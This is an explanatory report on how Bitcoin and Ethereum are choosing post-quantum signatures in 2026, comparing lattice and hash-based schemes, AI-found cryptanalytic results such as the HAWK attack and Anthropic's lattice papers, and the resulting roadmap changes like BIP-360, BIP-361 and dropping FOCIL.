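A Falcon-512 public key represents a grid of 512 by 512 numbers. Written out in full, the grid would take about 459 kilobytes, and only eight such keys would fit in a Bitcoin block. The actual key takes 897 bytes because the first column determines all the others. Each later column is the previous one shifted down one place, with the number that drops off the bottom moved to the top and its sign reversed. ML-DSA uses the same pattern in blocks of 256 by 256.

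Sceptics worry that an attacker could exploit the pattern in a structured lattice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the pattern and treat a structured lattice like any other. But nobody has proved that attackers can't exploit it.

HAWK, the lattice scheme that Anthropic's model attacked in July, is the main example of a scheme weakened by its structure. Blockstream attributes the attack to an algebraic feature of the number system HAWK used. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the smaller of the two proposed versions, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the larger. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition.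 Doubling its key sizes would have restored the security but removed its main advantage, compactness.

The attack seriously weakened HAWK's concrete security, but no thief could have used it, because 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take about ten million years at a billion billion operations a second. It did not extend to the other lattice schemes. HAWK relied on comparatively young problems, whereas researchers have studied those behind Falcon and ML-DSA for decades. The attack therefore makes Buterin's forecast more plausible, but it does not show that either of those schemes will be next.

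Major claims about lattices can also turn out to be wrong. In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems in general. By 15 August, three researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work and that repairing its analysis would not help, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

### Anthropic's lattice papers

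On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice results found by one of its models. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

Quasi-polynomial growth is between the polynomial growth of most practical algorithms and the exponential growth that cryptographers want from an attack. Let n be the size of the repeating block, which is 256 in ML-DSA and 512 or 1,024 in Falcon. If an attack takes exponential time, doubling n doubles the exponent of its running time. For a fixed number of blocks, the new algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Written as a power of 2, its running time has an exponent that grows with the square of log n, so going from 256 to 512 raises that exponent by only about 27%.

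As with 3SUM, a better growth rate does not settle how much computation an attack would need at real sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined this question after Anthropic shared the results with several of the panel's members on 16 November. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, called the scale of the attack "galactic". The group used AI models to make the attack as efficient as it could, and still estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-DSA and of ML-KEM, NIST's lattice standard for encryption keys. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach.

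CIRG expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will make real keys easier to break. ML-DSA is partly protected because its stronger versions use more blocks of the same size, while the new speed-up applies as the blocks get bigger.

The results on ordinary computers matter more for Drake's warning, since his worst case does not involve a quantum computer. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. CIRG counts the findings as meaningful evidence in favor of unstructured lattices. However, it also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time, which again describes how their running time grows, not how much computation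 they need at real sizes.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their undisclosed findings about other cryptography did not affect those standards either. Both assurances cover ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA. They do not formally cover Falcon, because NIST had selected it but had not published a draft standard as of Blockstream's August assessment. However, Ryan listed Falcon among the schemes that the November result does not break.

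Ryan advised people who already use these schemes to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change would be more dangerous than the new algorithm. CIRG recommended continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the lattice attack needs. It also advised adopters to choose the highest security level they can support, and urged NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. It asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each.

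As of 7 December 2026, Buterin's two-year forecast, which runs until October 2028, had not come true for either ML-DSA or Falcon. The November algorithm showed that structure can help an attacker as lattices grow, but it did not make any key in use easier to attack.

### How much fits in a Bitcoin block

The sizes below come from Blockstream, except those for SHRINCS, which are from the August draft of *SHRINCS*. The values in brackets apply when a SHRINCS wallet has lost its count and uses the fallback.

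| | Schnorr (secp256k1) | ML-DSA-44 | Falcon-512 | SLH-DSA-128s | SHRINCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key (bytes) | 32 | 1,312 | 897 | 32 | 48 |
| Signature (bytes) | 64 | 2,420 | 666 | 7,856 | 548 or more (5,777) |
| Witnesses per block | 41,666 | 1,071 | 2,559 | 507 | 6,711 (686) |
| Simple payments per block | 7,250 | 950 | 2,000 | 500 | 3,800 (650) |
| Signer must keep a count | No | No | No | No | Yes (no) |
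| Merging several signatures | In use | Research | Research | Only with general-purpose proofs | Only with general-purpose proofs |
| Software and hardware support | Widespread in wallets | Major software libraries | Early implementations | Some libraries; slow on small devices | Prototype |
| Main assumption | Discrete logarithm | Structured lattices | Structured lattices (NTRU) | Hash function | SHA-256 |

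A witness is the part of a Bitcoin transaction that holds the data authorising it, here one public key and one signature. Each witness byte uses one of the 4 million units in a block. The first count divides 4 million by the combined size of the key and signature and ignores everything else in the block. The second adds about 455 units to that size before dividing, to cover the rest of a payment with one input and two outputs, and rounds the result to the nearest 50.

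Both counts assume that Bitcoin keeps its current size rules and that each payment reveals a key. Today, though, a Taproot payment stores its key in the output, where each byte uses four units. The counts also omit a few bytes of labels and the transaction that pays the miner.

With SLH-DSA-128s, the network could process fewer than one simple payment a second. Falcon would allow four times as many, and everyday SHRINCS signatures nearly eight times as many. SHRINCS, which is hash-based, is therefore the most compact option for wallets that can keep an accurate count, but lattice signatures are smaller for those that can't.

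Replying in *Hash-Based Signatures for Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Future*, the developer Greg Maxwell pointed out that any scheme can use a hash in place of its public key. A Falcon address could therefore be as short as a SHRINCS one. But the owner would still have to reveal the full key when spending, so hashing it does not change the counts.

The comparison also depends on the security level. ML-DSA-44 is in category 2 of NIST's five security categories, while the other post-quantum versions in the table are in or aim for category 1. Blockstream argues that Bitcoin should choose at least category 3, because coins may sit untouched for decades while attacks improve. Apple and Cloudflare already use category 3 or higher for lattice-based key agreement. In category 3, an ML-DSA key and signature take 5,261 bytes together, so only 760 pairs fit in a block. Falcon has no category 3 version, so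 Blockstream recommends Falcon-1024, which is in category 5. Its key and signature take 3,073 bytes, so 1,301 pairs fit in a block.

November's result complicates the case for Falcon-1024, which gets its extra security from a larger repeating block. For the problems that Anthropic's algorithm covers, enlarging the block adds less protection against quantum computers than people had thought. At the sizes used in practice, older attacks still need much less computation, so Falcon-1024 keeps its advantage for now. EconoTimes reported that Blockstream's assessment was unchanged on 5 November, more than three weeks before the papers came out.

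### The case for each family

The main argument for hash-based signatures on Bitcoin is that the network already has to trust SHA-256, a point that a participant named Alex made in *PQC*, a discussion among Bitcoin developers in May. A failure of structured lattices, by contrast, would harm only a network that had adopted them. Hash-based signatures are also fast to check. The SHRINCS working group estimates that nodes could verify them 4 to 16 times faster per byte than Schnorr signatures.

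Lattice-based signatures are more convenient for people who sign often or on many machines. Riard, the developer who objected to the cost of SHRINCS's fallback for Lightning, named Falcon as a more compact alternative. Kudinov, who works on both families at Blockstream, wrote in the May discussion that even the slower version of Falcon, which uses whole-number arithmetic, is more efficient than SLH-DSA.

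Supporters also hope that the algebra will restore features that hash-based signatures lack. With Schnorr signatures, two joint owners of coins can produce one 64-byte signature under one key. With SHRINCS they would need two keys and two signatures, which take up 1,192 bytes in total, and with Falcon-512 the total would be 3,126 bytes. Jump Crypto described research that merges many Falcon signatures into one proof, as well as lattice schemes designed for joint signing. But *Lattice-based Signature Schemes for Bitcoin* (Zakharov, Kudinov and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind Blockstream's assessment, found that the algebra had not yet produced practical constructions for this. Until it does, joint owners would pay more with Falcon than with SHRINCS.

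Extended public keys are in a similar state. Blockstream's researchers designed a way to derive new ML-DSA keys from public information while still using standard signatures on the network, but they have not completed its security proof. Their method also requires everybody to share the same grid A, so a break of that grid could affect every key. The only published method for Falcon would increase the signature to about 23.7 kilobytes.

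Programmers find ML-DSA the easiest lattice scheme to implement safely because it uses only whole numbers. It already ships in OpenSSL and Apple's cryptography software. Falcon-1024 needs about 90 kilobytes of memory to sign, which is a lot for a hardware wallet. A wallet can sign with 16 kilobytes, but signing then takes about twice as long.

Blockstream concluded in August that it would choose Falcon-1024 if it had to pick a lattice scheme for Bitcoin immediately, but that a hash-based scheme was the conservative choice for the near term. It expects Falcon to become more attractive once NIST has finished the standard. Blockstream's researchers helped design SHRINCS, so its preference for hashes is not neutral, but its reasons are sound for coins that rarely move. A long-term holder gains little from Falcon's convenience and bears the full risk of an unexpected mathematical attack over decades.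 Falcon may be the better choice for a Lightning operator who signs on many servers.

### Using both families

A network can avoid relying on one family by requiring a signature from each. A Falcon-512 key and signature together with an everyday SHRINCS pair would take 2,159 bytes, less than a single ML-DSA-44 pair, and a block could hold 1,852 such witnesses. Falcon-1024 with SHRINCS, at 3,669 bytes, is also slightly smaller than ML-DSA-44 alone.

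The combination would also protect owners from counting mistakes. If a restored wallet reused a one-time SHRINCS key, a thief could forge that half of the authorisation but would still need to break Falcon. However, developers would have to write and check two sets of unfamiliar code, and a failure in either could leave owners unable to spend. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

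Blockstream suggests replacing the large hash-based fallback inside SHRINCS with Falcon. An owner who lost count of their past signatures would then add roughly 1.6 or 3.1 kilobytes to the ledger instead of 5.8. But the network would accept either type of signature, so a thief who could break Falcon might spend the coins through the fallback. Hiding the Falcon key behind a hash until the owner first needed it could reduce that risk.

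Solana is the clearest case of a large network that leaned towards lattices. Its two main software teams, Anza and Firedancer, studied the question independently and both chose Falcon, as Solana (2026) announced in April. They wanted compact signatures because the network handles thousands of transactions a second. By December the developers had added hash-based signatures to the plan, for validators and as one of three options for backup keys. The other two options, Falcon-512 and ML-DSA-44, are lattice-based. Basis Desk reported that a prototype reached 18,500 transactions a second on 11 October with post-quantum signing switched on.

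Backup keys from both families help only if the network discovers that a scheme is broken and rejects its signatures before thieves exploit it. A rule that always requires both signatures protects coins even while an attack on one scheme is secret.

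## How Ethereum's plan changed

Ethereum's researchers had chosen hash-based replacements before Drake's warning, and they kept to that choice through the autumn of 2026. But they now wanted the replacements sooner, and by early December developers had cut one of the two main features from an upcoming upgrade to make room.

### What has to be replaced

Ethereum's own rules depend on elliptic curves in three places: users' accounts, validators' votes and the data that rollups post.

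Ordinary accounts authorise payments with ECDSA, so a break would let thieves empty any account that has ever sent a transaction.

Validators vote on which blocks belong to the chain, and sign their votes with BLS signatures on a curve called BLS12-381. Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, counted 898,286 active validators on 15 August, with about 41.8 million ether as collateral. Each one votes once every 32 slots of 12 seconds, which makes about 28,000 votes per slot. Ethereum can handle so many because BLS signatures add up. Validator number i hashes the message to a point M on the curve and multiplies it by a private key dᵢ to get the signature Sᵢ = dᵢM. For validators who sign the same message,

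S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …)M

The sum is itself a valid signature under the sum of their public keys. It takes 96 bytes, however many validators sign.

Someone who could break BLS keys could vote as other validators. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the collateral vote for it, so an attacker with enough forged votes could finalise a version of the chain that reverses earlier payments. Even a few forged votes would do harm, because the rules destroy part of a validator's collateral if it signs two conflicting votes, and the attacker could sign the second one. But if each key took a week to break and all validators had equal collateral, one computing cluster would need more than 11,000 years to break two thirds of the keys. A slow attack therefore threatens rich accounts much more than it threatens the voting.

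KZG commitments, named after the cryptographers Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, protect blobs, the large batches of data that rollups post to Ethereum. Most nodes download only samples of each blob and check them against a 48-byte commitment that fixes its contents. The scheme treats the 4,096 numbers in a blob as values of a polynomial p, and the commitment is the point p(τ)G, where τ is a number that nobody is supposed to know. Participants in a public ceremony in 2023 jointly created τ, which stays secret as long as at least one of them deleted their share.

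The ceremony also published the point τG, so anyone who solved its discrete logarithm would know τ and could forge proofs about the contents of any blob. Nodes might then accept samples that do not fit together into any real blob, and a rollup's users might be unable to work out their balances or challenge a false claim about them. Even a slow attack would be enough, because the whole system relies on the same secret.

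On 2 December, EconoTimes reported Drake as saying that his proposed upgrade would replace ECDSA, BLS and KZG together. Applications such as Tornado Cash have their own elliptic-curve proofs, which this upgrade would not fix.

### The plan before October 2026

Drake published his lean Ethereum proposal on 31 July 2025, more than a year before his warning. It would make a hash function the only cryptographic building block in all three places, replacing BLS with hash-based signatures and KZG with hash-based commitments. Buterin has described the move to hash-only cryptography as already under way.

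In January 2026 the Ethereum Foundation set up a post-quantum team under Thomas Coratger and made post-quantum security a core priority, according to The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026), which traces the Foundation's internal research on the subject to 2019. For the validators, researchers considered merging lattice-based Falcon signatures but preferred hash-based ones. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* explains that secure settings for the lattice approach are very hard to choose and that its security proofs often rely on techniques that may not hold against quantum computers.

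The Ethereum Foundation's protocol researchers and engineers published the most detailed schedule before the warning, *EF Protocol* (2026), on 7 September. They aimed to make Ethereum's base layer fully quantum-resistant by December 2029 and planned for Q-day as early as 2030, which they called a deliberately aggressive assumption. The December 2029 deadline was non-negotiable until at least January 2027, when they would reassess quantum progress with outside experts. The post does not schedule a similar review of AI progress.

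Ethereum changes its rules through a series of hard forks. Glamsterdam was due in December 2026, followed by Hegotá and then by four forks with placeholder names, I*, J*, K* and L*. Each had a part in the plan:

- Hegotá would let accounts choose their own signature scheme.
- I* would add a registry where validators record hash-based keys in advance.
- J* would bring a "minimum viable" version of post-quantum Ethereum, with hash-based user transactions and enough protection elsewhere to keep the network running through Q-day, though with weaker guarantees.
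- L* would complete the job with post-quantum votes from all validators. The Foundation was considering moving this step forward to K*.

The Hegotá feature, known as Frames (EIP-8141), matters most to ordinary users. It would let each account define what counts as a valid signature, so an owner could switch to a hash-based key without waiting for everyone else. But the old ECDSA key might still control the account after the switch, so in September the Foundation also wanted a companion proposal, EIP-8151, to stop the old key from authorising actions once an account has its own code.

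### How thousands of signatures fit into one proof

Validators would replace BLS with leanXMSS, a version of the stateful XMSS scheme. A validator can keep count of its signatures more easily than a wallet can, because it should never vote twice in one slot, so the slot number can serve as the count. The public keys are only slightly larger, at 52 bytes for leanXMSS and 48 for BLS, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Researchers Lay Out Post-Quantum Key Registry*.

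The signatures are a much bigger problem. Each takes roughly 3,000 bytes, and they cannot be added together the way points on a curve can. With 28,000 votes per slot, nodes would have to download about 84 megabytes of signatures every 12 seconds.

The solution is to replace the signatures with a proof that somebody has checked them. leanVM is a virtual machine that runs a program and also produces a proof that it ran the program correctly. The process would go roughly like this:

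1. Validators send their votes and signatures to an aggregator, a computer that collects them.
2. The aggregator uses leanVM to run a program that checks every signature. leanVM keeps a record of each step.
3. leanVM turns this record into a short proof that all the checks passed.
4. The aggregator publishes the proof and a list of who voted. Other nodes check the proof and never need the signatures.

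WHIR, a proof method that four cryptographers published in 2024, does the compression in the third step. The record of the run is a long list of numbers. The prover treats them as values of a polynomial and computes many more values of it, which spreads any error through most of the longer list. The prover then hashes the longer list into a tree and publishes the root, so nobody can change an entry afterwards.

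The verifier requests entries at random positions. If a false record must differ from every valid one in at least half of the positions, the chance that 128 random checks all miss the difference is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. To save work, WHIR uses random numbers the prover could not have predicted to fold the list into a shorter one. It repeats this, checking each fold, until the list is short enough to inspect directly. The method needs a secure hash function but no elliptic curves, so it fits the hash-only plan. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026), WHIR is already part of leanVM.

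Particle.news' *Ethereum Launches Post-Quantum Roadmap With 2029 Upgrade Target* reports that an aggregated proof is about 125 kilobytes. If one such proof covered a whole slot, nodes would download about 670 times less data than with separate signatures.

This saving requires a lot of computation from the aggregators. Checking one signature takes about 160 hash calculations, so checking all the votes in a slot takes about 4.5 million, or 374,000 a second. leanVM has to prove each calculation, which takes far longer than doing it.

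For this reason, researchers originally designed leanVM around Poseidon, the hash function that takes little computation to prove but has an algebraic structure. On 13 August 2026 Drake announced that the Foundation was dropping Poseidon from its plans for the base layer and would use "SHA or BLAKE" instead. He called the Poseidon effort an eight-year, eight-figure rabbit hole. Newer proof systems, which calculate directly with bits, could prove ordinary hash functions fast enough. Ivezic cites a prototype called Flock that proves 30,700 Keccak calculations a second on one core of an Apple M4 Max chip.

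Nobody had broken a recommended full-strength version of Poseidon, but after nearly two years of paid attempts, researchers still could not say with confidence how much computation an attack would take. Drake was also already considering AI when choosing cryptography, two months before his warning. His announcement cited the attack on HAWK that Anthropic's model had found in July. The same model improved on known attacks against Poseidon by less than a factor of ten.

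### Earlier targets in November

The steps that followed the warning differ widely in authority. Drake speaks for himself when he posts a date. The Foundation controls its own staff and money, but a fork needs the agreement of the independent teams that write Ethereum's node software, who settle its contents on regular core developer calls.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status as of 7 December |
|---|---|---|
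| 4 November | Drake aims for a post-quantum Ethereum by December 2028 | Personal target |
| 12 November | Ethlabs' pqai27 plan for 2027 is in the news | Proposal, without agreement |
| 23 November | The Foundation puts hardening against quantum computers and AI first | Decision about its own work |
| 24 November | Foundation researchers choose Keccak-256 | Recommendation |
| 3 December | Drake calls for "cryptographic war mode" | Personal appeal |
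| 4 December | Basis Desk reports that FOCIL is out of Hegotá | Agreed by core developers |

Drake's date was a year earlier than the Foundation's but close to one he had already given. In August he expected a production version of leanVM in 2027 and deployment in all three places in 2028, though he called those dates preliminary. Some coverage treated 2028 as the Foundation's new target. But on 25 November, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) still reported an internal deadline of 2029, so the earlier date was probably Drake's own.

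Even the December 2028 target may be too late by Drake's own estimate. EconoTimes reported that he saw a possible window of AI risk in 2027 and 2028.

Ethlabs, an Ethereum research group, wanted to move faster. It proposed its plan, pqai27, after discussions at Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference. Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes the goal for 2027 as a "pqai-ready" Ethereum, in which validators' voting is post-quantum and every user account has an accessible way to become post-quantum. Processing large numbers of post-quantum transactions would be a stretch goal. Ethlabs also wanted to harden node software against attacks by AI models. EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026) lists software weaknesses as a risk separate from faster codebreaking.

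Ethlabs withdrew "quick slots", its proposal to shorten the time between blocks, from Hegotá to free up its own staff. It also questioned FOCIL, the fork's main feature besides Frames. Dropping FOCIL would let developers ship Frames earlier. Ethlabs argued that FOCIL should stay only if developers could still meet the 2027 target with it.

How ambitious is that target? The September post counted three forks from Glamsterdam to the minimum version in J*, and five to full protection in L*. Starting from December 2026, each target date implies a certain pace:

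| Target | A fork every … to reach J* | A fork every … to reach L* |
|---|---|---|
| December 2029 (Foundation) | 12 months | 7.2 months |
| December 2028 (Drake) | 8 months | 4.8 months |
| December 2027 (Ethlabs) | 4 months | 2.4 months |

The Foundation called even a fork every 7.2 months "quite aggressive". Ethereum's recent forks have come about seven to fourteen months apart, so developers could not meet the 2027 date just by speeding up the September sequence. They would also have to combine forks or leave out some planned changes, as Ethlabs was asking them to do. As of 14 November, developers had not agreed to make pqai27 a network priority, according to EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026).

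On 23 November, the Foundation declared that hardening Ethereum against quantum computers and AI was its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team, Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported. The declaration named the same hash-based replacements for accounts, voting and blobs as the lean plan. The explicit preparation for AI and the extra staff were newer. The declaration did not adopt Drake's date or Ethlabs'.

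### The choice of Keccak-256

In a post dated 24 November, Foundation researchers recommended using one hash function, Keccak-256, for the whole migration. They compared it with candidates including Poseidon, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and SHA2-256 (known in Bitcoin as SHA-256).

Their main reason was security over decades. They wanted a hash with the largest public record of attempted attacks and a margin so wide that breaking it "would require completely new cryptanalysis", in the words Danga quotes. Keccak mixes its data in 24 rounds, and published collision attacks on members of the Keccak family get through roughly a quarter of them. BLAKE3 uses only seven rounds, and researchers have studied it less. AI might supply that new cryptanalysis, but with such a wide margin, even a substantial advance could leave most of the rounds intact.

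Their other reason was simplicity. Ethereum already uses Keccak-256 for account addresses and balances, and SHA2-256 elsewhere, so choosing either would avoid adding a third general-purpose hash function to every node. This is a reason to reject BLAKE3, but not to prefer Keccak-256 to SHA2-256, which is also faster on ordinary processors. The choice between those two presumably depended on the security margin.

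The drawback is slower proofs. BLAKE3 reaches about 2.2 million calculations a second on a 16-processor machine, while leanVM can prove a little over 500,000 Keccak calculations a second on the researchers' target hardware. That is only about a third more than the 374,000 a second needed to check today's votes, and aggregation adds more work. The comparison is rough, since the signature design may change with the hash and several aggregators can share the work. The researchers evidently preferred slower proofs to relying on a newer hash function.

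Keccak-256 is still only a recommendation, though headlines used the word "pick". No fork has adopted it for validators' signatures, and developers still have to agree on the signature scheme that would use it.

### War mode and the removal of FOCIL

On 3 December, the day after the US agencies announced the AI companies' discoveries, Drake called for "cryptographic war mode" and asked the crypto industry to prepare for all outcomes. Baird (2026) covered this in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*, under a heading that described Ethereum itself as entering war mode. Drake's call did not lead to an emergency fork.

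The core developers agreed on one concrete change that week, which was to remove FOCIL from Hegotá and focus the fork on post-quantum security, including Frames, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026). FOCIL's proponents withdrew their support for including it.

In September the Foundation insisted that FOCIL and Frames "must ship together safely". It wanted the people who work on the voting system to have almost no other work, because it needed them for the post-quantum forks. By December the same shortage of people had become an argument against FOCIL. Ethlabs also pointed out that nobody knew how well FOCIL would work with merged user signatures or with a post-quantum version of the voting rules, so developers might have had to build parts of it twice.

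### What the supporters of FOCIL lose

FOCIL stands for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists. A few specialised companies build most Ethereum blocks and can leave out transactions, for instance because a government dislikes the sender. With FOCIL, several validators would each list waiting transactions, and other validators would vote against a block that omitted valid transactions from those lists without a good reason. Keeping someone off the ledger becomes harder as more independent validators write lists.

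In *FOCIL Readiness for Hegotá*, a developers' discussion that predates pqai27, FOCIL's supporters reported that the specifications and prototypes were ready to adapt to Glamsterdam. One participant wrote that in countries with unpredictable regulation, censorship resistance "is not a philosophical preference" but the reason people build on Ethereum. For those users, delaying FOCIL prolongs an existing problem to reduce a risk that may never materialise.

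Privacy tools also lose a planned protection. The Foundation had intended another Hegotá proposal, Recent Roots, partly to let private transactions benefit from FOCIL's guarantee of inclusion. Without that guarantee, builders can refuse to include these transactions, no matter how well the cryptography hides the sender.

These arguments are strong if the delay is long and little gets done in the time it frees up. Hegotá's history gives reason to worry about schedules. The Defiant had expected the fork in the second half of 2026, but by September the Foundation thought teams could start implementing it only near the end of the year. Dropping FOCIL removes one source of delay, but Frames still needs extensive testing. Having fewer features in a fork also doesn't make it easy to avoid new bugs or safely upgrade hundreds of millions of accounts, both of which the Ethereum Foundation considers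 harder than choosing an algorithm.

FOCIL's supporters can propose it again for a later fork. But if someone breaks an owner's key and steals their ether, the owner cannot get it back without a rollback.

### How much the October warning changed

Ethereum had chosen hashes, planned Frames, set a deadline and decided to replace Poseidon before Drake's warning. His August schedule had already included the 2028 date.

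Drake's warning more plausibly influenced the changes made in November. The Foundation added AI to a priority it had previously described in terms of quantum computers, and Ethlabs put "post-AI" next to "post-quantum" in the goal of its plan. Both changes came before the US agencies' announcement and Anthropic's lattice papers, so those later events can't explain them.

However, the timing doesn't show whether the plan changed because of Drake's post or because of the events that prompted it. The people at Ethlabs and the Foundation had also read about OpenAI's mathematical results. In its summary, Basis Desk lists two reasons for pqai27: earlier government and company deadlines, and an OpenAI model that found and patched roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux. It doesn't mention Drake's post. Drake also works at the Foundation and could have argued for the same priorities there without posting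 anything.

"War mode" was a response to the December disclosures. FOCIL's removal probably has both causes, since Ethlabs had questioned the feature three weeks earlier, but the developers agreed to drop it only in the week of the agencies' statement. Dropping it changed the contents of one fork. In late November, the Foundation's deadline for full protection was still 2029, and the next scheduled chance to change it is the Foundation's planned review in January 2027.

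## How Bitcoin's plan changed

No organisation sets Bitcoin's priorities. Before October 2026, its preparations for replacing ECDSA consisted of research papers, mailing-list threads and two draft Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs), the documents in which developers describe changes to the network. BIP-360 would add a type of output that hides its public keys, and BIP-361 would retire the old signatures in stages. Neither includes a post-quantum signature scheme. As of 8 December 2026, both were still drafts with no activation date, but ten developers had outlined a larger upgrade that would move new coins off secp256k1.

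### BIP-360 and its rival

The owner of a Taproot output can spend it either by signing with the key that the output displays or by revealing one of several hidden scripts, which are short programs that state conditions for spending. *Pay-to-Merkle-Root (P2MR)* (Beast, Heilman and Foxen Duke, 2024) would keep the scripts and remove the displayed key. The output would store only a 32-byte root, made by hashing the scripts together in pairs. To spend the output, the owner would reveal one script, any signature it requires, and the hashes that connect the script to the root.

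Coins in such an output are protected only until the owner spends them, much like coins at an older hashed address. BIP-360's main advantage over the older formats is that its scripts have reserved instructions, which developers can later turn into checks for new signatures. Besides quantum computers, BIP-360 gives future mathematical attacks on elliptic curves as a second reason for the design.

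The data authorising a simple payment would grow from 66 bytes to 135, making the whole payment about 11% larger. Anyone could spend an output with only one script, which gives wallet developers a reason to include a second script, ideally a post-quantum one once that is possible.

BIP-360 got its number in December 2024 and its present design in July 2025, according to *BIP 360 (Pay-to-Merkle-Root)*. Bitcoin Magazine's *bitcoin advances toward quantum resistance* points out that the proposal's place in the official repository is not an endorsement. In July 2026 an independent developer reported in *BIP 360 (P2MR) implemented in Bitcoin Core on regtest* that the change to the network's rules took fewer than a hundred lines of code, so the programming is not what has held BIP-360 back.

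Some developers preferred a rival proposal, P2TRv2, which *PQC output type discussion* compares with BIP-360. P2TRv2 would keep Taproot's displayed key and add post-quantum signatures to the hidden scripts. Users would know from the start that a later soft fork was expected to switch off its elliptic-curve paths. Until then, payments would be as small as they are now.

Small payments matter if most people have to move early, as the developer Antoine Poinsot argued in June in a reply to conduition (2026), in *Aligning privacy incentives in P2MR*. Poinsot wrote that for Bitcoin to survive a quantum computer, the vast majority of users would need an output with an escape hatch long before anyone could be reasonably certain of the danger.

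The drawback of P2TRv2 is that thieves could read every key from the ledger if the soft fork came late. One participant in *Aligning privacy incentives in P2MR* favoured BIP-360, which hides keys, because they doubted that a decentralised network could react in time. But hiding keys gives the network only a little more time. A critic in *Public key recovery for EC leaves in P2MR (BIP-360)* noted that it protects only owners who never reuse an address, never share a public key and do not spend during the dangerous period.

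### BIP-361 and the dispute over freezing coins

Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset*, deal with the coins that people leave behind. BIP-361 assumes that Bitcoin already has a post-quantum output type, and it has two phases:

- **Phase A** begins 160,000 blocks, or about three years, after activation. Nodes reject payments to addresses that rely on the old signatures. Owners can still spend from those addresses, but only to the new type.
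- **Phase B** begins two years later. An ECDSA or Schnorr signature is no longer enough to move a coin, and the owner also has to pass a recovery test that a thief would fail, such as a seed-phrase proof.

Phase B was originally harsher. Nodes would have rejected all the old signatures under the earlier wording, which is shown in the changes in *Corrections to BIP-0361 on rescue protocols*. Recovery was only a possible third phase that needed more research. When the draft appeared in April, CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin’s quantum migration plan forces the network to choose* described it as a choice between frozen and stolen coins.

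Lopp had already argued against leaving vulnerable coins to whoever can break the keys, and BIP-361 adds an economic argument. Satoshi once wrote that lost coins make everyone else's worth slightly more. Lopp and colleagues reason that if thieves recover those coins, everyone else's must be worth less, and they call this "a theft from everyone". A fixed date would also give exchanges and wallet makers a reason to stop putting off the work.

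Opponents of a freeze object on grounds of ownership. Bitcoin's rules have always let anyone with a valid signature move a coin, however long it has been idle. A freeze would penalise owners who are in prison, ill or not following the news. Holders may also worry that once a majority has frozen coins for a good reason, it could do so again with less justification.

The new wording of Phase B reduces this conflict. Lopp and colleagues think the restriction would be "at most mildly confiscatory" if recovery tests covered most of the supply, though they admit nobody yet knows how much the tests can cover. The tests cannot cover the earliest outputs, which have no seed phrase. These include Satoshi's 1.1 million BTC, worth about $52 billion on 8 December.

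For these outputs, Lopp and colleagues would accept a separate proposal called Hourglass, which limits how fast anyone can spend them. If each block could include one old output of 50 BTC, thieves could empty Satoshi's 22,000 outputs in about five months. A limit of 1 BTC per block would stretch that to about 21 years. Thieves would bid against each other for the limited space, so miners would collect part of the stolen bitcoin as fees.

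Developers can add new signatures before settling any of this. A contributor to *In defense of a PQ output type* argued for keeping the two decisions separate, because choosing a signature scheme is much simpler than choosing whose coins to restrict. The developers who acted in December took this approach, promising new signatures and a new output type but not a freeze of old coins.

### What changed in the first week of December

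On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Post-Quantum Proposal Could Arrive in 2027, Blockstream Researcher Says* (2026) reported that Jonas Nick expected a concrete plan in 2027. The US agencies announced the AI companies' discoveries the next day.

On 3 December, nine developers, including Nick, said that making post-quantum signatures available was their top priority. *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) promises draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a signature scheme, its integration into Bitcoin's scripts and at least one new output type.

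The nine signatories wrote that they were "not aware of any concrete attacks" and had no non-public information, so their statement is not evidence that secp256k1 is weak. They signed as individuals, and Bitcoin's users can reject whatever they propose. But two of them, Nick and Pieter Wuille, helped write the specification for Taproot, Bitcoin's last major upgrade, so the drafts will get serious attention.

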